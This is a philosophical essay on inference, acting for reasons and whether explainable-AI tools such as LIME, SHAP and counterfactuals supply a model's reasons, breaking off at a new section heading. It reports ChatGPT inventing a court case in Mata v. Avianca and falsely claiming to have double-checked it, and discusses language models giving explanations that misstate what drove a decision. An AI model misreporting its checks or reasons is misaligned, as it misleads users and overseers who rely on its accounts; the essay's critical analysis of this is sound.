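Boghossian's requirement applies before anyone stops to review their thinking. Boghossian (2012), *What is inference?*, gives the example of a man who wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. The inference takes hardly any effort, but it is something he does consciously, unlike the visual processing that determines how far away the wardrobe is.

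One belief can also cause another without any reasoning. A blow to the head might leave a man who believes that it rained believing that the streets are wet. Boghossian's **taking condition** says what the blow leaves out. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, give his wording, which has two parts: a thinker who infers must take his premises to support his conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of this. The argument for it is roughly this:

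1. Inferring is something that a thinker does, and differs from having one belief cause another.
2. The best explanation of the difference is that the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws it for that reason.
3. So every inference involves such a taking.

Another argument appeals to the oddity of inferring something while denying that the premises support it. In McHugh and Way's example, someone concludes that she will pass a test because her horoscope promised great things, but also judges that horoscopes are no guide to test results. If inferring includes taking the premises to support the conclusion, she contradicts herself.

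McHugh and Way reply that a weaker rule would explain this just as well. Perhaps people who infer need not think that their premises support the conclusion, as long as they don't think that the premises fail to support it. McHugh and Way add that it would be just as odd to believe something while believing that there is no reason to believe it. Yet believing something cannot require a further belief that there is a reason for it, because that belief would require another, and so believing anything would require infinitely many beliefs.

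### Lewis Carroll's regress

The best-known difficulty for the taking condition is older than the condition itself. Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue about inference in the journal *Mind* in 1895. Nobody replied to it in his lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. The dialogue, Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, takes a small piece of geometry and goes like this:

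1. The Tortoise accepts A, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and B, that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. Achilles wants it to accept Z, that the two sides are equal to each other.
2. The Tortoise does not yet accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. It challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z.
3. Achilles asks it to accept C. It agrees, on condition that he writes C in his notebook with the other premises.
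4. Achilles now says that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. The Tortoise points out that this is a new claim, D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. It has not accepted D yet.
5. It accepts D, and Achilles then needs E. Some months later he has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise says there are several million to come.

The Tortoise accepts every claim Achilles puts to it but never draws the conclusion, because Achilles keeps turning the step from premises to conclusion into another premise.

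The man who infers that the streets are wet faces the same difficulty if his "taking" is a belief that he reasons from. He starts with two premises, that it rained and that rain means wet streets. The taking condition adds a belief that these two support his conclusion. If that belief is a third premise, the condition applies again, and he must believe that all three support the conclusion. Each new belief becomes another premise, so he would never reach the conclusion.

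A defender can say that the taking has some role other than that of a premise, perhaps helping the man to follow a rule of reasoning. McHugh and Way doubt that this helps. Since a rule is general and a taking concerns particular premises and a particular conclusion, the man would apparently have to infer that his case falls under the rule, and this inference would need a taking of its own.

They find a similar regress when they ask what makes a taking rational. A detective believes that the fingerprints on the weapon support the conclusion that the butler did it. She presumably inferred this from something more general about fingerprints and weapons, since nobody just sees that one thing supports another. But that inference required a further taking, which must also have been rational.

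Some philosophers say that taking is an intuition, in which the premises just seem to support the conclusion. An intuition may not need a justification, so this view helps with the detective's case. It is less clear how it helps with the Tortoise, who could have the intuition and still not draw the conclusion. Boghossian responds to these problems by suggesting that inference is primitive, meaning that it cannot be analysed into simpler parts. Wright (2012) thinks philosophers should drop the taking condition instead, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot plausibly account for all the knowledge that people ordinarily gain by inference.

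Boghossian seems to have moved some way towards the critics. In a later paper, he returns to the rain example, which he had first used to introduce inference. He describes it as quick and effortless, and says that it seems to involve no state of taking, though an adult would be capable of one.

Carroll's regress counts heavily against the most obvious version of the taking condition, on which a reasoner has a second-order belief about her premises and reasons from it. At some point a thinker has to go from premises to conclusion without first adding a belief that the step is a good one. The regress does not refute every version of the condition.

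### Children, animals and treating something as a reason

The taking condition may also demand too much of the thinker. If taking is a belief that one thing supports another, anyone who infers needs the concept of support, of a reason, or of probability. A three-year-old who looks for her ball under the sofa because it is not under the chair seems to be reasoning, but she probably has none of these concepts. Treating taking as an intuition instead does not help much, because an intuition that one thing supports another seems to need the same concepts.

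In *Prime Time (for the Basing Relation)* (2019), Errol Lord and Kurt Sylvan try to keep what is right in the condition while requiring less. They say that a thinker must *treat* a consideration as a reason, which is a matter of what she is disposed to do. A child who treats "it isn't under the chair" as a reason to believe "it's under the sofa" is disposed to give up the second belief if she stops treating the first as a reason for it. She can have this disposition without representing anything as a reason.

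But a bare disposition is not enough for reasoning. In a case Lord and Sylvan describe, a brain lesion disposes a woman to believe one thing whenever she believes another. She has the right pattern of beliefs, but she is not reasoning. Lord and Sylvan therefore require a competence, meaning an ability to move between thoughts in accordance with some rule. The rule can be a bad one, since people often treat as reasons things that are not reasons. They borrow the notion of competence from Sosa and do not define it in simpler terms, so a critic could fairly complain that they have replaced an unexplained state of taking with an unexplained ability.

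The main example separates treating something as a reason from responding to a good reason. Sam knows that Terry's car is in the driveway, and that if Terry took the bus to work, the car would be there. He concludes that Terry took the bus. The car is good evidence for this, but Sam uses an invalid rule, which infers "P" from "if P then Q" and "Q". If Terry shares a lift with colleagues on Wednesdays, the car would be poor evidence on a Wednesday, but Sam would still draw the same conclusion. The car is his motivating reason on both days, but its being a good reason does not explain his belief on either day.

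One objection is that a disposition, even a skilled one, leaves out the thinker's point of view. Someone who answers a question produces the right words and also understands them as an answer. Similarly, someone who responds to a reason may need some awareness that it calls for the response. But this awareness could be implicit, and it need not be a belief about beliefs. In *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, Melis (2026) argues that work on rational dispositions and on reasoning in animals points to an unreflective kind of taking, which would come close to what Lord and Sylvan want.

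### Glock and Alvarez on animals

*Wittgenstein and Beyond*, by Pfisterer, Rathgeb and Schmidt, summarises a disagreement between Hans-Johann Glock and Maria Alvarez about whether animals without language can act for reasons. Glock holds that reasons are what an agent believes or wants to achieve, such as facts and goals, and not the agent's mental states. An animal that pursues its own goals could then act for reasons without thinking about its mind. Glock distinguishes acting for reasons from reflecting on them, and he does not claim that animals can reflect on reasons.

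Suppose a dog runs along a fence, finds a gap and goes through it to reach a bowl of food. Glock thinks the gap can be the dog's reason for going that way. Alvarez objects that the behaviour Glock cites can be explained without assuming that animals are aware of facts. The dog might see the gap and go through it without being aware that there is a gap. She also thinks that Glock underestimates the complexity of the abilities that his own explanation attributes to animals.

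Keil notes in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism* that Glock's conclusion depends on his objective view of reasons. But that view also raises a problem for Glock, because facts have the structure of sentences, and it is not obvious that a dog can grasp anything with that structure. Niederl tries to solve this problem in *Why did the chicken really cross the road?* by treating reasons as states of affairs, which are less finely divided than facts. The dog would then need to respond to the gap as favouring a route, and that response would have to explain why it went that way.

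Niederl draws on *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, in which Melis and Monsó think that many animals clearly respond to evidence without reflecting on it. They also cite experiments in which some animals seem to respond to signs that their evidence is unreliable. Critics reply that these experiments do not favour a reflective explanation over a simpler one. So whether animals reflect is disputed, but the case that they adjust to what their evidence supports is much stronger. Alvarez could accept that animals adjust in this way and still deny that they act for reasons. She disagrees with Glock about whether animals are aware of facts, but neither of them thinks an animal must reflect on its own thinking to act for reasons.

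### Reasons about the world, and reasons nobody has in mind

People who deliberate mostly think about the world rather than their own minds. In an example from Schlosser's *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, Mona is thinking of spending a weekend in Paris. Her reasons are that she has never been there and that the Louvre has a great exhibition on. She does not add that she wants to see Paris, although she obviously does. But someone with an obsessive desire may count the fact that he has it as a reason to see a doctor, and that reason is about his own mind.

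This supports Manson's claim that people who explain their reasons are exchanging first-order content. Manson offers this account as an alternative to two others. On one, a listener understands a reason explanation by applying an unspoken psychological theory. On the other, there is no such theory, but reasons are still mental states. When Mona says "there's a great exhibition on", her friend seems to need neither. He sees why Paris looks worth the trip to her.

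Manson's account works best while the person giving a reason still accepts it. Suppose Mona arrives and discovers that the exhibition closed last week. If someone asks why she came, she can no longer answer "because there's an exhibition". She has to say that she thought there was one, which is a remark about her own past belief. This takes some self-knowledge, but only the ordinary kind that memory can supply.

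Daniel Dennett went much further than Manson in separating reasons from the minds of those who act on them. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. There is a good reason for this, because the chick will get more food, but nothing in the chick represents that reason. Natural selection favoured chicks that behaved this way. Dennett called such reasons "free-floating rationales" and thought they existed for millions of years before any creature could state one.

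It would be odd to say that the cuckoo chick pushes out the eggs *for* this reason. If someone replaced the eggs with pebbles, the chick would probably push those out too, even though pebbles would not compete with it for food. A biologist who cites the extra food explains why cuckoos have this behaviour, but does not describe anything the chick takes into account. Dennett's examples therefore show that behaviour can have a rationale that no one represents. They do not show that having such a rationale is enough to count as treating something as a reason, and Dennett thought that human beings, who ask each other for reasons, can do something that cuckoos cannot.

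### Whether reflection makes beliefs better

Sosa distinguishes two grades of knowledge. A person has animal knowledge when her belief is true because of her competence, as when she recognises a friend's face. She has reflective knowledge when she also competently judges that her belief meets this condition. Sosa argues that people want their beliefs to be reliable, and that reflection makes them more reliable by letting people check how they came to believe something. He concludes that reflective knowledge is better than animal knowledge, or "more admirable", but does not say that people know nothing without it.

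Hilary Kornblith denies that reflection improves reliability in this way. Jennifer Nagel (2024), in *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*, quotes his remark that there is "no second-order magic". A person who checks a belief is forming another belief, by a process that can also go wrong. If she had to check every belief before trusting it, she would have to check that second belief too. Kornblith also thinks that people who reflect usually just approve what they already believed, and become more confident but no more accurate. They often invent reasons that had nothing to do with how they came to the belief, as psychologists have found in experiments on confabulation.

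Nagel partly agrees with Kornblith, but she finds a tension in his view. If reflection is an ordinary mental process, it is strange that it misleads people so much about how well it works. She tries to identify when reflection works well or badly, and uses chatbots as an extra test. Her evidence about chatbots dates from 2023 and 2024.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed court decisions that would help him get around a two-year time limit. In the spring of 2023 he used ChatGPT, which produced several, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a case that did not exist. When Schwartz asked whether it was real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked and that the case was in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, although that version had no access to either.

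According to Nagel, the names of the databases were a likely continuation for a language model because they often occur in texts about whether a case is genuine. The invented case was also already in the conversation, which made a story supporting it more probable than a retraction. ChatGPT's "double-checking" therefore closely resembled the reflection that Kornblith warns about in people. A human assistant could also have invented a case, but would have known that a real citation has to come from a real court.

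Nagel then gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, a new arithmetic problem about how many pizzas to order for a basketball tournament. The model wrote out its steps and reached the right answer, 39. When she asked how it had got there, its account matched the steps and added a little detail. She also gave it the problem with an instruction to answer in one short sentence, and it answered 61. When she asked how it had arrived at 61, it worked out 41, called this a mistake, and after more muddled arithmetic settled on 64, without ever explaining the 61.

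The two trials fit Nagel's idea that an explanation is better when it can draw on written steps. But there were only two trials, and an explanation that matches the written steps shows that the model could repeat them, not that they produced the answer. Nagel says the good explanation was more than confabulation *if* writing out the steps was crucial to getting the answer right. GPT-4's wrong answer without the written steps is some evidence that it was. Neither explanation mentioned the model's training or activations, but people don't describe their neurons when they explain a sum either.

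She finds the same pattern in people. Reflection clarifies a belief when people have just reasoned their way to it and remember the steps. It can also do so when the answer now comes to them at once but they used to work it out in stages, as with a familiar kind of sum, because they can still go back through those stages. If the belief was a random mistake, there are no good steps to recover, and they are likely to collect more arguments for what they already think.

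Spelling out arguments can be useful if other people are listening. Nagel cites research on a logic puzzle, the Wason selection task, in which small groups did far better than people working alone, including groups whose members began by defending different wrong answers. She replies to Kornblith that reflection helps mostly by letting others correct a person's reasoning. This is a good defence of giving reasons in public, but it gives little support to the claim that people see their own reasons clearly, and Nagel accepts that they often do not.

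### Having, acting on and giving a reason

These arguments look more consistent if we distinguish between having a reason, acting on one and giving one to somebody else. A toddler standing on a railway line has a reason to move, even if she knows nothing about trains. She doesn't need to monitor herself, treat the train as a reason or answer to anyone. Philosophers sometimes use a stricter sense, in which a person has a reason only if it is available to her. Lord and Sylvan, for example, think she must have access to the relevant fact and treat it as a reason.

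Acting on a reason plausibly requires treating it as one. Schlosser argues that an agent's desires and beliefs can cause an action, and make it look rational, even though she sees no reason for it. He therefore distinguishes explanations that cite such states from those that cite what the agent took as a reason. An explanation of the second kind can be true even if the agent does not monitor her own thinking accurately. An officer can refuse an applicant because of his debts, which she sees as grounds for refusal, without noticing that they moved her. An agent also does not seem to need to answer to anyone for her reasons, since a hermit can gather firewood because winter is coming. Brandom, who ties reasons to a practice of asking for them, would add that the hermit first learned language from other people.

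Giving a reason to someone else does make the giver answerable for it, as the clerk who signed the refusal letter was. Giving it well also requires treating the consideration as a reason. The officer can meet both requirements by talking only about debts, repayments and banks.

But the officer usually also means that the applicant's debts are why *she* refused him. While she is still deciding, she can express this simply by reasoning aloud. Afterwards, she is making a claim about her past thinking, and to get it right reliably she needs self-monitoring, or at least an accurate memory of how she decided.

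## Analysis of explanation tools: whether they reveal a model's reasons

A loan officer can draw on her memory to explain why she refused a loan last week, but a bank usually has to run a separate tool on a scoring model to explain its output. Philosophers disagree about whether such tools can supply a model's reasons.

### What the tools output for a refused loan

Suppose the bank's model scores applicants on three features: debt ratio, postcode and time in current job. The pass mark is 600. A typical applicant has a debt ratio of 30%, an ordinary postcode and five years in her job, and scores 675. The refused applicant has a debt ratio of 50%, lives in a postcode where many borrowers have defaulted, started her job last year, and scores 555.

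One widely used tool, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation), builds a simpler model that imitates the bank's model for applications close to hers. This simpler model is a weighted sum of the features, and the weights serve as the explanation. Babic and colleagues object that a straight line can follow a curve closely at one point but not everywhere, so two applicants refused by the same model can receive different weights. They call the result a rationalisation. This seems too harsh, because a feature's effect on the model's output can differ between applicants, and both sets of weights could be accurate for the applicants who receive them. A bigger problem is that nothing in the bank's model determines which applications count as close to hers, and a different choice can produce different weights.

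SHAP, another leading tool, uses **Shapley values**, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the people who produced it. In an example from Babic and colleagues, Alice and Bob share a ride that costs 20 dollars, and Alice has the better passenger rating. If Alice books first, her ride costs 10 dollars and adding Bob costs another 10. If Bob books first, his ride costs 15 dollars and adding Alice costs 5. Each person's share is the average of what they add to the cost in the two orders, which is 7.50 dollars for Alice and 12.50 for Bob.

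For a scoring model, the features take the place of the passengers. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* features, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*. The term *v(S)* is the score when the features in *S* have the refused applicant's values and the others have the typical applicant's values. The square bracket gives the change in the score from adding feature *i* to the group. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Suppose the model gives these scores:

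| Features set to her values | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 675 |
| Debt ratio | 615 |
| Postcode | 655 |
| Time in job | 665 |
| Debt ratio and postcode | 565 |
| Debt ratio and time in job | 605 |
| Postcode and time in job | 645 |
| All three | 555 |

With three features, the fraction is 1/3 when *S* is empty or contains both of the other features, and 1/6 when it contains one of them. The calculation goes like this:

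- Debt ratio: 1/3 × (615 − 675) + 1/6 × (565 − 655) + 1/6 × (605 − 665) + 1/3 × (555 − 645) = −75
- Postcode: 1/3 × (655 − 675) + 1/6 × (565 − 615) + 1/6 × (645 − 665) + 1/3 × (555 − 605) = −35
- Time in job: 1/3 × (665 − 675) + 1/6 × (605 − 615) + 1/6 × (645 − 655) + 1/3 × (555 − 565) = −10

The three values add up to −120, which is exactly the gap between her score and the typical one. But they don't show that her postcode lowers the score by 20 points for someone with typical debts and by 50 points for someone with debts like hers. The −35 is an average that describes neither person. Her debts alone would not have made her fail, since a typical applicant with those debts scores 615 and passes. Debts and postcode together lower the score by 110 points, 30 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley values split those 30 points evenly between them. For large models, SHAP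 can usually only estimate the values, because the number of groups doubles with every added feature and passes a billion at thirty.

A **counterfactual explanation** gives the smallest change to an application that would have reversed the decision. If *x* is her application, *f* the model and *d* a measure of the distance between applications, the tool looks for the *x′* that minimises *d(x, x′)* while *f(x′)* is at least 600. Suppose that, with her postcode and job, the score falls steadily from 645 to 555 as the debt ratio rises from 30% to 50%, which is 4.5 points for each percentage point. She needs 45 more points to reach 600, so the bank can tell her that she would have got the loan with a debt ratio of 40%.

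The bank could also tell her that she would have got the loan at a different address, because her application scores 605 with an ordinary postcode. The model does not determine whether a change of ten percentage points in her debt ratio is smaller than a move across town. That depends on how the bank measures distance, so a bank that wants to avoid mentioning postcodes could choose a measure that always picks out the debt ratio.

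These methods compare inputs with outputs, whereas researchers who trace a circuit look inside a neural network for patterns of activation that respond to something recognisable, such as heavy debts. They follow how each pattern strengthens or weakens later ones, then suppress a pattern and check whether the output changes as they expected. If the bank's model were a neural network, they might conclude that her debts and her postcode together activate a pattern that also responds to past bankruptcies, and that this pattern takes 30 points off her score. That would explain the extra points she lost for the combination, which the Shapley values hid. Researchers have traced circuits in language models too.

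Each of these outputs is a first-order description. LIME's weights describe a simplified copy of the model, so they describe the model itself only as far as the copy is accurate. Shapley values and counterfactuals describe how the score depends on the application, and a circuit describes some of the steps between them. *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (2021) lists counterfactual explanations as non-causal but distinguishes them from justificatory ones, which explain why a decision is good. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) similarly holds that, across the field, people who request explanations of models are asking at most about causal relationships among a model's variables.

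The output is easy to mistake for a set of reasons, partly because "counts against" has two senses. The applicant's postcode counts against her by lowering her score, whereas a normative reason counts against a loan by making lending a worse idea. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a statistics blog, describes the most common kind of explanation as a function that takes a case and a prediction and returns something about the features, such as importance scores. Such a function does not return normative reasons. The figure of −35 therefore doesn't answer an applicant who asks why her postcode *should* matter, which *Explaining Explanations* (2018), a survey of the field, calls a "why-should" question.

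### Zerilli's defence of simplified explanations

Critics of explanation tools often object that the explanations are incomplete and may not reflect how a network computes its answers. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, replies that explanations of human decisions have the same faults, and that people still use them to judge whether a decision was justified. When a town council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, such as a belief that the ban will protect the area's recreational facilities. They don't need to know what happened in the councillors' brains.

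Zerilli relies on Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A chess player could in theory predict a computer's moves from its electronics, but it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules. Zerilli claims that something in the interpretation of a machine's behaviour can play the role that beliefs play in the interpretation of a person's, not that machines literally have beliefs.

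On this account, an explanation is often good enough for judging a decision if it meets two conditions:

1. It is brief enough to understand, usually because it has the form of beliefs and desires.
2. It predicts what the system will do with other inputs, at least as well as people's explanations of their own decisions predict what they will do.

The second condition excludes many convenient explanations. If the bank tells the applicant that it refused her only because of her debts, she can point to people with the same debts and the same time in their jobs who live elsewhere and passed with 605. An explanation that meets both conditions may still show that the decision was bad. It lets someone who already knows about lending, sentencing or chess judge whether it was.

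Zerilli's best example is a network for telling wolves from huskies. The wolves in its training pictures usually had snow behind them, and LIME revealed that the network had learned to rely on the snow. Zerilli rewrites this as a short argument: snow indicates a wolf, this picture has snow, so it shows a wolf. Anyone who knows what a wolf is can reject the first premise and dismiss the classification as unjustified.

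The example shows that a simplified explanation can be enough to discredit a decision. But "the network relied on snow" is a causal explanation, and it discredits the classification just as well as the version that attributes beliefs to the network. Zerilli more or less accepts this, allowing that explanations that don't mention beliefs would also do if they were brief and predicted well. Phrasing the explanation as a reason is then a convenience for the listener, and the explanation need not reveal anything that was a reason for the network.

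Another of Zerilli's cases shows the difference between predicting a decision and giving the motivating reason for it. Suppose a model estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending from their age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An explanation that cited race would be misleading, because race is not an input. Zerilli still thinks the explanation would be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. That may be right for an auditor looking for discrimination. But if a person made the estimates without knowing the prisoners' race, it would be false to cite race as her motivating reason, because nobody can base a decision on a fact she doesn't know.

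Zerilli also describes cases in which knowing what a model relied on is not enough. One system associated asthma with a better chance of recovering from pneumonia. A doctor who learns that the system lowered a patient's estimated risk because of his asthma still does not know how to interpret this. The association probably arises because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively, in which case it would be dangerous to classify them as low-risk and send them home. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects the comparison with human decisions because people's stated reasons also shape what they do next.

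### Herbert and April

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, begin with responsibility rather than justification. In their main example, Herbert, a human resources manager, is filling a senior post, and one of the applicants is April, a Black woman. If a fully automated system rejected her because of her race and sex, she might have nobody to fairly blame, since the developers, the people who accredited the system and the company that bought it might all have been unable to foresee that output. Baum and colleagues therefore want a person to make the final decision, except in cases such as self-driving cars, where there may be no time to hand over to one.

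Putting Herbert in charge is not enough. People are directly responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing. If Herbert follows a biased recommendation from a system he has good reason to trust, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. An explanation could alert him, even if the system never used her race directly. He might see that the system gave a lot of weight to her college, her hobbies and her postcode, and realise that the college is historically Black and the neighbourhood mainly Black.

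Baum and colleagues then consider a harder case. Herbert has put April among his top three because of her work experience, her grades at Yale, a foreign language and her time abroad. The system puts her in the top ten but not the top three. It may be biased or faulty, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, so that the facts Herbert counted in her favour together count against her. Without an explanation he cannot tell which, and whatever he decides will be arbitrary. Comparing his past hiring record with the system's may not help, because the records may be equally good and it is hard to measure whether someone hired the best applicant. He also cannot treat such disagreements as rare exceptions, because a system that only ever confirmed his view would be useless to him.

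They conclude that Herbert needs an explanation, and that a reason explanation suits him best because he can weigh the system's reasons against his own. These have to be motivating reasons, since the system may have relied on something false or irrelevant. They apply this idea to computers using what they call a functional picture, in which a system's motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining its output. The system need not be aware of the information as favouring anything.

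Baum and colleagues argue convincingly that Herbert needs an explanation, but their argument gives less support to the claim that he needs a reason explanation. Suppose a tool shows that the combination of Yale, the language and the time abroad lowered April's rank, and an engineer adds that past employees with this profile mostly left within a year. Herbert can then weigh that against her strengths. He has learned only about the system and past employees, and he judges for himself whether a short stay is a good ground for rejecting her. Baum and colleagues allow that other kinds of explanation could work if people interpret them properly.

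The functional picture also leaves open which role information has to play to count as a reason. Davidson's climber had a wish and a belief that determined what his hands did, but they were not his reason. Similarly, if the software misread an accented letter in April's name and gave her the lowest rank by default, the accent would determine the output, but it would be strange to call it the system's reason for ranking her last. Baum and colleagues would have to say which causal roles make something a reason, which Davidson despaired of doing even for people.

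### Graff's two objections

Graff argues against Zerilli and against Baum and colleagues. Graff divides philosophical views of reason explanation into two broad families and says the output of explanation tools fits neither.

On causal or dispositional views, such as Davidson's, motivating reasons depend on states that cause an action or dispose the agent towards it. They also involve a normative attitude, because the agent sees a consideration as favouring the action. Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's states could ground such an attitude. If this is right, the functional picture includes the causal role of a reason but omits the normative attitude that makes it a reason.

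On interpretative accounts, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Graff infers that such an explanation must answer normative "why" questions accurately and involve recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff argues that black-box models and the tools for explaining them do not meet these requirements, and warns that calling the tools' output "reasons" could create false expectations and lead people to rely on the models too much.

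The first objection's "it is unclear how" would also apply to a loan officer, since nobody has shown how her neurons ground her normative attitudes either. Graff needs a difference between the officer and the model. One possible difference is how they respond when something cancels the force of a consideration, as when a guarantor agrees to cover the applicant's debts. The three-feature model has no input for guarantors, so it will give the applicant 555 with or without one.

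The bank could add guarantors as an input and retrain the model on past loans. The new model would probably subtract fewer points for debts when there was a guarantor, and a guarantor would make little difference to the scores of people without debts. Someone who treated debts as a reason to refuse, and saw that a guarantor removed that reason, would show roughly the same pattern. But training would pick up any other regularity in the same way, such as snow appearing behind wolves in photographs. The officer can also handle objections that no form covers. If the applicant shows that the debts belong to another woman with the same name, the officer can see that they are no reason to refuse her, whereas the model's score will change only after someone corrects the figure.

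The first objection works well against scoring models, though perhaps not for the reason Graff suggests. These models have few, fixed dispositions, which is a better ground for denying that they treat debts as a reason than a general doubt about causal states. More detailed explanation tools would not change this conclusion. For example, *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) describes a method that assigns "reason vectors" to neurons and tests them by intervening on the neurons, but a successful intervention establishes only a causal role.

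For the second objection, suppose the applicant asks why living in her postcode should count against her. The bank's staff can answer that borrowers there have defaulted more often. That may be the bank's reason for using postcodes, but it does not obviously explain how the model assessed her case. A defender of Zerilli could argue that the wolf network's classification was more reasonable than it looks, because most of the wolves in its training pictures were standing in snow, and on that evidence snow was quite a good sign of a wolf. This defence fails when we ask whether the network would still rely on snow if it learned that the photographers had only looked for wolves in winter. Nothing short of somebody retraining it on new pictures would count as its learning this.

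A chess computer does better than a scoring network, because an interpreter can explain why it gave up a bishop, and then why the open file was worth a bishop, before reaching the desire to win, where the explanations end. Zerilli concedes that a scoring network's corresponding "desires" are almost trivial, since its goal is to assign the kind of scores it assigns. Graff's requirement therefore seems to allow degrees, with scoring models near the bottom.

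Neither objection requires a decision-maker to examine its own thinking. A colleague who knows the officer well can explain her refusal and answer further questions about it in her absence. A scoring model that monitored itself well enough to report all its activations perfectly would still fail both of Graff's tests. It lacks something closer to treating a consideration as a reason, and it lacks someone who can answer for how it assessed the case.

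### Whether the objections apply to language models

Graff's article is about black-box models and the tools people use on them from outside. A language model that reads loan files is also a black box, but the applicant can question it directly. If she asks why her postcode should matter, it will write an answer, often a sensible one, and it will answer her next question too. She can also tell it about the other woman with the same name. The scoring model's narrow, fixed dispositions counted heavily against it, but that description does not fit a language model well, because it can take in almost any objection a person can type.

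However, Graff asks for *accurate* answers about the decision-maker, and a language model that refused her because of her postcode could still write a convincing explanation that blamed her debt. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad uses the term "reason-shaped prose" for text that only looks like an exchange of reasons. Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons match what influenced its output, so the second objection is largely an experimental question here.

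If a model changes its loan decision from "refuse" to "approve" when told that the debts are someone else's, it may have treated the debts as a reason, or it may give way to anybody who objects. A researcher could test this by raising an irrelevant objection, such as one about the colour of the applicant's eyes. If the model gives way to that too, it probably was not treating the debts as a reason.

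The requirement of recognisable concerns is harder to test experimentally. A language model can write as if it cares about fair lending, and with different instructions it can write like a debt collector, so it is difficult to say which concerns are its own. In the March 2026 dissertation *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff argues more generally that AI systems, which would include language models, have no moral reasons now or in the foreseeable future because they do not share in the human "form of life". The phrase is Wittgenstein's, and Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff* explains the idea in terms of a moral community whose members learn from each other and hold each other responsible, and to which AI systems do not fully belong.

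Graff's argument is about answerability as much as about anything inside a model. It also concerns moral reasons, whereas a high debt ratio is first of all a reason to *believe* that someone will not repay. It is not obvious that only members of a moral community can treat evidence as evidence. The argument seems stronger on whether it is fair to use the applicant's postcode, because she may want somebody who can accept blame. Even there, Graff allows that systems may be able to respond properly to morally relevant features within limited domains.

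### Justifying the use of the model instead

Babic and colleagues agree with Graff that LIME and SHAP do not supply motivating reasons, but their main objection is that the tools produce approximations after the fact. Accurate circuit tracing would resolve much of that objection but not Graff's. Building on earlier work by Babic and Cohen, Babic and colleagues propose looking instead for normative reasons to use the model.

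Babic and colleagues compare assessing an algorithm's decision to hearing an appeal in court. An appeal judge checks whether the reasons in the written judgment are sound. She does not usually investigate whether the trial judge, a former prosecutor, secretly favours the police. In their main example, an algorithm ranks a hundred patients who need a kidney. The first fifty places go to White patients in their fifties in poor health, and the other fifty to Black patients in their twenties in good health. Tom, one of the Black patients, is 57th and wants to know why. Babic and colleagues think a list of feature weights would be little use to him. They think he should be told how the queue takes account of need, the chance of a successful transplant and the years of life patients could gain, and whether it respects principles such as never counting race. They find it hard to see how anybody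 could justify this queue.

They argue that people have to do this work because facts about what a population approves of do not determine what is right. Most people could have supported slavery, and it would still have been wrong. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, also want justifications that connect a system's behaviour to goals and principles, and say that current tools were not designed to give them. Peters (2024), however, argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that the tools can provide publicly acceptable justifying reasons for the outputs of opaque systems in science. According to a notice from the research group MINT, *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

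The proposal has a clear advantage for the loan applicant, who can ask the bank for reasons. The bank can treat debts as a reason to refuse a loan, and its staff can defend or withdraw what they say. The model does not need any second-order perspective.

The comparison with appeals is less reassuring than it looks, because a trial judge writes and signs her own reasons, while a bank that justifies a model's output afterwards can choose whichever respectable reason fits. Babic and colleagues accept that an appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe, so causes matter at least sometimes. Causes also seem to matter in another of their examples, in which a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. The rule may still be fair if the White patients really are sicker, but perhaps not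 if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. To find out which is true, somebody has to investigate what produced the refusals. Checking later diagnoses might be enough, without looking inside the model, but the hospital would still be looking for a causal explanation to learn whether its justification holds.

Herbert would have a different complaint. Suppose the company convinces him that the hiring system is fair overall and chooses better than any manager. He now knows that using it is justified, but not whether it ranked April below his top three because she is likely to leave or because of a fault. He could defer to it every time, but then there would be little point in having him make the decision.

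## Systems built to justify their outputs

LIME and SHAP recover only causes, which is unsurprising because they work on models that were not designed to be explained. Since the 1970s, engineers have also built systems meant to justify their own outputs. These systems are a fairer test of the claim that AI explanation only provides first-order description.

### MYCIN's rules and XPLAIN's record

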